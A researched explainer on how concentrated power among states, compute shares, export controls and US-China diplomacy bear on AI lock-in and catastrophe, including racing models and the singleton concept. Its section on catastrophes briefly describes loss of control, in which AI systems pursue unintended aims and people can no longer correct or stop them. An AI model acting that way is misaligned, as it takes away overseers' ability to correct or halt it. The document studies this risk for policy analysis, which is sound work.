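# How concentrated power among states affects the risk of lock-in and catastrophe from advanced AI

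## What does it mean for power among states to be concentrated, and what is lock-in?

Concentration of power among states is the degree to which one or a few countries hold the world's military, economic and technological capacity. After the Napoleonic Wars, several great powers of similar strength met regularly to settle the affairs of Europe. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union were the two dominant powers, and after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States was the only one. The subject is part of international relations, but artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken it up because some of them expect AI to give the leading country a lead that no rival could close. They disagree about what would follow. Having fewer powerful states might make it easier to control a dangerous technology, but it might also allow one bad government to determine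 everyone's future.

### Counting the great powers

Political scientists usually describe the distribution of power by counting the most powerful states, which they call poles. A unipolar order has one pole, a bipolar order two, and a multipolar order three or more. Scholars disagree about what qualifies a state as a pole. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, a journal article on how to measure polarity, sorts them into three groups. Some compare countries on all their material resources together (population, territory, wealth, technology and armed forces). Others add intangibles, such as ideological appeal and whether other states accept a country as a great power. The article supports the approach of a third group, who count only military power and require only that a country's economy can sustain its forces.

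The choice of definition matters because the wealthiest states are not always the strongest militarily. In 1937 the United States had 35% of world manufacturing, against about 14% for the Soviet Union, 11% for Germany and 3.5% for Japan, yet scholars class the period as multipolar. In 1948 Soviet output per head was only 18% of the level in the wealthier Western countries, but scholars class that order as bipolar because Soviet forces could hold the United States in check. The article treats both cases as support for a military definition. By that definition, a technological or industrial lead from AI would change how states rank only after a state converted it into military power.

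Counting the great powers is also less precise than measuring how concentrated power is. Suppose the second-strongest state has half the strength of the first in one world and a twentieth in another. Both worlds may count as unipolar, but power is far more concentrated in the second. A state that far ahead is a dominant state, or a hegemon in the vocabulary of international relations. Dominance gives a state less control over others than an empire has. The United States had no competitor in the 1990s, but it could not control the behaviour of every other country.

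### Names for advanced AI

Writers use several terms for the kind of AI that could upset such an order. *Transformative AI* is the broadest term and means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field.

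An *intelligence explosion* is a self-reinforcing burst of AI progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper of September 2026, describes it as years of progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. A developer whose systems could do that work could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and those copies would help build better successors. But shortages of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns to research could slow or stop this loop, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on the paper.

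### Three distributions that can come apart

Arguments about AI and world order often switch between three distributions: power among states, AI capability among states (which countries can build and run the most capable systems), and power inside the leading state (how many people and institutions have a real say in what it does). An invented case helps separate them.

Three hypothetical countries, Arvel, Brenn and Corda, have equal economies, armies and nuclear arsenals. A laboratory in Arvel then builds an AGI, and neither of the other countries has anything close. At that point the world is still multipolar, but AI capability is concentrated in one state. Arvel can use its AGI to build factories and weapons and to make discoveries, while Brenn and Corda can copy it, buy access to it or steal it. The balance survives if they acquire the capability faster than Arvel converts it into economic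 and military power. Otherwise, the world may be unipolar within a few years, even without a war.

Arvel's AGI may be controlled by a government that courts, voters and a legislature can restrain, or by the laboratory's director and four officials. Generals in Brenn would count the same capability in both cases. But the people of Arvel would live under very different governments, and so would everyone else if Arvel came to dominate the other states. Power among states could also be concentrated while AI capability was widely spread, if a dominant state published its AI systems for anyone to run.

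The distributions of power among states and within them influence one another. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the idea that the United States should race to superintelligence, argues that if a superintelligent system gave a state a decisive military advantage over other states, the few people who controlled it would have the same kind of advantage over the rest of their own country. A coup would then be far more likely to succeed. This argument has force only to the extent that the military advantage is real and a handful of people control the system.

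The phrase "a state's AI capability" is a simplification, because companies build the leading AI systems in the United States. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that the distinction between state and company matters less than it seems. The government can buy what the companies make or build closer ties with them, and foreign governments may assume a close link where none exists. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

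### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

A lead so large that other states no longer matter is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Patell and Guest use a newer definition from a forthcoming work by Coates, in which it is the ability to get the outcomes one prefers across every means of power and to hold that position indefinitely. The definitions differ on how long the advantage must last. A state that had such an advantage, declined to use it and lost it ten years later would have met Bostrom's definition, which describes what an actor could do at a given moment, but not the newer one.

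Nobody knows whether AI could provide either. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers it plausible that after a large intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could disarm every other military and become a de facto world government. Patell and Guest are more doubtful, because a state would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below the level it finds unacceptable. That would require meeting several demanding technical conditions at once.

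An actor that fully used such an advantage might create a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

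The definition allows for many kinds of agency. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. A set of enforced norms might also qualify. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor compliance, holdouts gain by joining, and the code spreads until it governs everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, it functions as a government without any office or ruler. A singleton can also contain great internal variety, as a liberal democracy does. Conquest by a dominant state is therefore only one way to create a singleton, and a state can dominate a unipolar world for decades without creating one.

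All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and the benefits Bostrom lists follow from this ability. A singleton could end arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war. It could stop a scramble to colonise space that would use up the resources there, and steer the long-run evolution of intelligent life away from dystopia. It could also prevent one state or elite from seizing a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. This last benefit is odd because such a seizure is itself a way for a singleton to form. Bostrom answers that a singleton set up beforehand could share the gains more fairly than one imposed by a winner.

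The chief danger Bostrom lists is that a singleton could turn out bad, as states sometimes do, but with harm extending to the whole civilisation. Some singletons would also be heavily burdened by bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force could itself be dangerous while other powers can still fight back. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, and he thought that one might last for ever once formed. He offered both views as opinion, supported by a long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations.

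### Lock-in

This debate differs from older ones about great powers because an arrangement might never end. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the long-run future locked in at some time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a real chance.

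The uncertainty they mean is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats truly unpredictable processes, such as the weather, as random. Suppose this observer gives a 50% chance today that people in the far future will choose their own rulers. An event that moves this chance to either 2% or 98% locks the feature in.

Lock-in can therefore be good or bad. A permanent guarantee of basic human rights would count, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold permanently. They see a plausible case for institutions that can be changed only in a few ways that people endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. Human extinction is also lock-in, since it permanently settles almost every question about humanity's future. Lock-in can also result from dispersed power,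 with nobody in charge, although it is commonly pictured as the work of a world tyrant. In their other example, many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions, which could make global coordination permanently infeasible.

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), instead describes lock-in as a state where key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that this depends on whose ability to make changes one has in mind. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adds that in some of the most worrying cases the people in power could change society but never will. He calls the 2023 definition the best he knows, but grants that it sets no precise threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". It also doesn't distinguish a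 rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time, so whether a given lock-in is good has to be argued separately.

### The catastrophes at issue

Three disasters recur in the literature on AI and the balance of power: loss of control of AI, war between great powers, and lasting tyranny. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) call a catastrophe "existential" if humanity could not recover from it, and they include permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

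Loss of control means that AI systems more capable than people pursue aims their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, competition increases this risk because a state or company that fears falling behind may deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. War could come from a struggle over AI or from the fear of losing one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example that if the United States started to pull clearly away from China, China might have reason to use force while it still could. A government could have this fear even if a decisive advantage were impossible, as long as it believed one might be possible. Such a war could kill enormous numbers of people without locking anything in, or it could decide who shapes the long-run future.

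In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs break the extreme case into three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A dominant state may have done only the first. Whether it goes on to the others depends largely on who controls it, which is hard to infer from the number of great powers.

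### Coordination and outside checks

When there are fewer independent powers, fewer governments must agree before the world can slow or halt a dangerous technology, and a singleton needs no one else's agreement. But having fewer powers also takes away the pressure that outsiders put on a state that goes wrong. Bostrom lists several ways this pressure works today: competitors overtake a stagnant state, foreign armies intervene, people emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and more successful societies serve as a model for reformers. None of these would work against a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself as a substitute.

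History gives some support to this worry. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other states defeated it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Checking the Soviet system in this way required only a more attractive rival, but defeating Nazi Germany required a world war, which is one of the catastrophes that concentration might prevent.

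## Who could take decisive action on advanced AI today?

No country could by itself halt advanced AI development worldwide today. The United States comes closest, because most of the world's AI computing power is on its territory and its companies build most of the leading systems. But China has capable developers and would not have to obey a US order to stop. *Decisive action* means a step by one actor or a small group that settles how the whole world develops or uses advanced AI, such as an enforced halt or a bid for dominance. Whether a country could take such a step depends on its resources, what it can withhold from others, and whether its leaders want to act.

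### How concentrated is power now?

The most common measure of AI capability is *compute*, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the United States at about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the power of AI chips working together) in May 2025 and China at 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same percentages, but as shares of the systems in its dataset, not of all clusters worldwide. Epoch AI's regularly updated research page, *Geopolitics of AI*, has a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates measure different things, so the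 lower figures don't show that either country's share has fallen.

A simple formula turns such shares into a single measure of concentration, the *effective number of powers*:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one country's share of the total. Two countries with half each give N = 2, and ten countries with equal shares give N = 10. If one country has nearly all of the total, N is close to 1.

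For compute, the American and Chinese shares contribute 0.72² + 0.10², or about 0.53. The remaining 18% adds almost nothing if many countries divide it and 0.03 if one country has it all, so N is between 1.8 and 1.9. For gross domestic product (GDP), N is about nine. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that the United States had about 26% of world output that year and China about 17%, while no other country had more than 5%. For military spending, N is about six, based on figures for 2024 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

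| Yardstick | United States | China | Effective number of powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 56% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Military spending, 2024 | 37% | 12% | about 6 |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | 26% | 17% | about 9 |

The row on models uses the count of notable releases in Stanford's AI Index. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* (Data Party THU) reports 50 for the United States, 31 for China, five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The Next Web (2026) gives China 30, which doesn't change the result. China had 15 a year earlier.

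An effective number of nine for GDP overstates how many great powers there are, because dozens of small and middling economies raise the figure although none of them could challenge the United States. The figure also depends on how economists treat price differences between countries. China's economy is already larger than America's if they adjust for the lower cost of goods in China.

Private investment figures understate China's spending on AI, because the Chinese state pays for much of what private investors finance in the United States. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* cites an estimate that the Chinese government spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together. It also reports that China generates twice as much electricity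 as the United States, and that 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, against 32% for American ones.

### Is the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar?

Political scientists disagree about what to conclude from figures like these. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2023) argue that a multipolar world would need at least three states of roughly similar strength, and that no third state comes near the United States and China. They don't think the world is bipolar either, because China can contest American forces close to its own coast but can't project military power around the globe as the United States does. They call today's distribution of power "partial unipolarity", in contrast to the more complete American dominance of the 1990s.

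Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper reply in *Yes, the World Is Multipolar* (2023) that multipolarity requires only that more than two states have significant power. Past multipolar orders were often very unequal, so a large American lead doesn't rule out multipolarity. Øystein Tunsjø argues instead in *The Return of Bipolarity in World Politics* (2018) that the world is bipolar, because China has come close enough to the United States in power and moved far enough ahead of everyone else.

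These scholars mostly agree on the facts but disagree about how close to the leader a state must be to count as a pole. The case for multipolarity is weaker in AI. Segal calls the AI world bipolar, which fits the number of models better than the distribution of compute, since the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Tugendhat and Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that only the United States and China control enough elite researchers, energy and capital of their own. The Gulf states have energy and capital but lack researchers, while the United Kingdom has researchers but not enough energy or capital.

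### How far behind are Chinese and open models?

The American lead in compute has not produced an equally large lead in AI systems. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, American and Chinese models traded first place several times after early 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model was ahead by only 2.7%. But a percentage on a test doesn't show how long a follower would take to catch up. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

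Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. This is shorter than the average lag for Chinese models, partly because the open-weight group includes American models such as Meta's Llama series.

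Neither estimate covers models released since the spring of 2026. Both may also understate the American lead, because companies don't release everything they build. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to a group of organisations that would use it to improve their cyber defences, according to CFR. A lead of a few months is still short for any government that hopes to act before others have the same technology, except during an intelligence explosion.

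### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls can stop Chinese companies from legally buying the best chips, but they can't remove chips already in China. The US government has also changed its policy several times. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it lifted the restriction. China then restricted H20 imports itself. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China, including a limit on shipments of each product to half the volume sold to customers in the United States.

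Smuggling has partly undone the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. That would be roughly a third of China's compute, though only about 3% of the world's.

The researchers used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China. First, they added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. These similar results are somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows how much smuggling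 goes undetected, and the 90% confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling grew quickly once it became profitable, with the central estimate for 2025 about three times the one for 2024.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which the controls largely allowed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If remote access provided a quarter, a country with 10% of the world's AI compute on its soil could use about 13%.

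On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Its new rule requires a licence to export chips to a data centre anywhere that would give companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes more computing power than about 750 H100s provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). That is about a thousandth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already brought into China. Exporters now also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to be diverted (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies with existing deals have 90 days to obtain the licences.

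China would find it much harder to replace the chips with its own than to smuggle or rent them. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. China gets around export controls within months, but stopping it from doing so could hold it back for years.

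### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

American control over chips depends on a few other countries. An anonymous industry analysis, Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), gives approximate shares for each stage:

- **Netherlands:** ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
- **Japan:** Its companies supply more than 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits.
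- **Taiwan:** TSMC makes about 92% of leading-edge chips.
- **South Korea:** SK Hynix and Samsung have about 88% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.

These numbers come from a weak source, but better sources support the same general picture. Stanford HAI also finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a similar American, Dutch and Japanese hold on chip-making equipment when GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was new. This concentration has lasted through several generations of AI.

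Any one of these governments could interrupt the production of new AI chips, for American companies as well as Chinese ones. In this respect, power over AI is less concentrated than compute is. But withholding machines or memory would only slow the growth of compute. Existing data centres would keep running, and developers could keep improving their models on them. These governments are also not fully free to act, because all four rely on the United States for security. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has since 2019 withheld the licences that ASML needs to sell extreme-ultraviolet machines to China.

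Control over extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines erodes slowly because they are hard to smuggle and maintain. Smugglers can hide a server in a shipping container, but one of these machines is about the size of a bus and needs its manufacturer's engineers to keep it working. China would have to develop its own version, along with the many other tools and materials used with it.

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths and other minerals that chip makers need. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on rare earths. It then agreed to suspend them, and in exchange the United States suspended for one year, until 9 November 2026, a rule that extended trade restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*). The threat won China a concession from a much stronger AI power. A general breakdown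 in trade would still hurt China more than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks.

### Legal power over companies

Governments can also act through the companies under their jurisdiction. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from such companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The American government could therefore stop most large training runs in the country with an order to a handful of cloud providers. The order could also cover some data centres that these companies own abroad, as well as DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google. Tugendhat and Ahlberg point out that DeepMind would be subject to American export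 controls in a crisis.

The American government has less practical control than its legal powers suggest because it relies on the companies for both technology and expertise. According to Stanford HAI, it spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, less than a tenth of American private investment in 2025 alone. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party has more control over its companies, although their interests sometimes differ from the state's.

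A domestic order applies only within the country that issues it. If the United States shut down its frontier developers, Chinese developers could reach the same level in less than a year, judging by the average lag, unless their progress had depended on American advances. Open-weight models spread across borders even faster because nobody can recall a published file. Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models. However, a ban would mainly affect people in the United States.

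### Military and cyber force

A state could try to destroy or sabotage a rival's data centres, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. A few sites contain much of the most advanced capacity. The United States has the greatest ability to strike them anywhere in the world, but China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Force is therefore a realistic way to stop AI development in a weak country, but it would be extremely dangerous to use against a great power.

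Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war immediately, and more states can carry them out, but their effects may not last. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, had broken about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Iran replaced them within months. An attacker who wanted to stop AI development for longer would have to keep attacking while the target improved its defences and perhaps moved its equipment underground.

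### Do the leading states want to act?

The United States and China together have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute and more than nine-tenths of its notable models. If both governments chose to slow frontier development and enforced that decision at home, no other country could soon take their place. So far they have agreed to exchange information and made a general promise about military AI.

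In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council used "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the State Council promised it in November.

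The presidents returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced an agreement on a different matter, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described Xi's position more broadly, reporting that he told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On the day of the meeting, officials had not yet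 settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian news report.

The military promise goes further than the one Xi and President Joe Biden made in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it doesn't limit the systems either country may build, and neither can easily check whether the other is keeping humans involved. The main disputes also remain. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among them, and Washington issued its new chip rule only three days before the presidents met.

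Trump opposes slowing AI down, and said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he told other leaders that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has called for international cooperation and more help for developing countries. China gives up less by asking for shared rules and open technology while it is behind, so Xi's speeches are weak evidence of what China would do with a lead.

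At home, the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments, although the US government could compel the country's AI companies more easily than any other government could. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, so a signatory could abandon it without penalty.

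Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, thinks binding limits on frontier AI are close to impossible under present conditions, because rivals can't trust each other to hold back and other governments want the economic growth. It thinks this could change after a serious AI disaster, as nuclear safety rules did after Chernobyl. But a crisis might make governments willing to act before they have a good plan, and they would have little time to make one.

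### What do experts expect by 2035?

Foreign-policy experts disagree about whether AI capability will stay this concentrated. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt, Segal and colleagues, reports on a CFR survey of its members and those of partner institutes, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. Of the respondents, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Only about 10% placed themselves near the centre of the scale, so the average response would reflect few respondents' views.

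Respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, with major countries following different rules. A plurality thought a US-China agreement was the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement.

Respondents also said which events would change these forecasts. More than 60% said a serious accident or the nationalisation of a leading AI company would concentrate capability, and 53% said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. Surprisingly, 43% thought a binding treaty would also concentrate it. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents had nuclear arms control in mind, where treaties limited how many countries had the weapons. If they are right, an agreement to restrain AI could also entrench the countries that already lead.

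The respondents were not a representative sample of experts. Among those who gave details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Views differed widely by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of the oldest group. But giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall figure only from 46% to about 49%, still leaving experts almost evenly divided.

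## Do fewer powerful states make restraint easier?

If AI capability stays concentrated in a few states, fewer governments will have to agree for AI development to slow down. But those few must still want to slow down, and each may prefer that only the others do.

### Why a dominant state might pay for everyone

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Great Depression was so long and deep because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain had once done so by keeping its markets open and lending money in crises, but it was no longer able to, and the United States was unwilling to take over. Political scientists developed this argument into *hegemonic stability theory*, which claims that international order is easier to maintain when one state is dominant, because that state gains enough from order to maintain it.

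Suppose that slowing down AI costs 10 in lost growth and prevents harm worth 40 across the world. A state that receives 30% of the benefit gains 12, so it comes out ahead even if it pays the whole cost. A state that receives 20% gains only 8 and won't pay alone. In a world of five equal states, each would wait for another to act, although a slowdown would leave them better off by 30 in total.

Duncan Snidal replied in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can also provide the shared benefit. If two of the five states split the cost, each pays 5 and gains 8. Neither can leave its partner to pay the full 10, because the partner would gain only 8. It is hard to settle which two states pay, since each would rather benefit without paying. Snidal also pointed out that a dominant state might use its strength to make weaker states pay.

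Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlast the dominance of the state that set them up. Governments find it easier to keep an institution than to negotiate a new one, and they can use it to check whether others are keeping their promises. The United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund and the postwar trade rules, and both survived as the American share of the world economy shrank. If Keohane is right, a country with a temporary lead in AI could use it to set up inspections that would still work after the lead had gone.

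Britain could make the emergency loans Kindleberger described without anyone's help, but one country's slowdown does little good if other capable countries carry on. The benefit of 40 appears only if everyone near the frontier slows down, so a dominant state would have to pay or force the others to join. The cost isn't fixed at 10 either, because a state that slows down also risks losing its lead, and the size of that risk depends on what its rivals do.

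### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. The teams can be companies or countries. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

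A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ means skill matters more compared with cutting corners. Skipping every precaution gains a team one point, which is decisive when μ is 0.5 but matters little when μ is 10.

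The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

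Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win, so it expects to be harmed by its own shortcuts less often.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

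| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk in every row, and so does reducing enmity. But greater enmity can offset the benefit of having fewer teams. Two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities (42%) are almost as dangerous as five that are half as hostile (45%). A world with two bitter rivals might therefore be little safer than one with several countries on better terms.

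Information raises the risk because some teams learn that they have reason to gamble. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to make up for it, and a leader that learns its rival is close cuts corners to stay ahead. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. But making everyone's capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When shortcuts matter a great deal and enmity is moderate (μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5), the risk with two teams is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

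More teams can also lower the risk, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. In this case the most capable team always wins, and only weak teams take risks. With five teams, the best one is very unlikely to be weak.

The model's main weakness is that rivalry is its only reason for taking risks. In the model, a team with no competitors would choose complete safety, which always works. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether a single project would be safe, because it assumes that one would be.

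Later models changed some of these results. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022) found that information can reduce risk when it shows competitors that they are far apart. It also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that a large enough subsidy for one competitor's computing power could make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because it would let that competitor be careful. But subsidizing a competitor that was only somewhat more careful than the rest often increased the risk. If that is right, a slight concentration of AI capability could be more dangerous than none.

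A more recent two-player model from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the model has four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the follower comes to think a catastrophe would harm it more, but cutting off the follower's chips doesn't have the same effect.

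### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a catastrophe could happen without a race. Several well-meaning actors each decide whether to do something that would affect everyone, such as publishing a model that could help people design viruses. Each estimates the danger, and some estimates are too low. Even if most actors hold back, the most optimistic one may go ahead, and a single release is enough to put everyone at risk.

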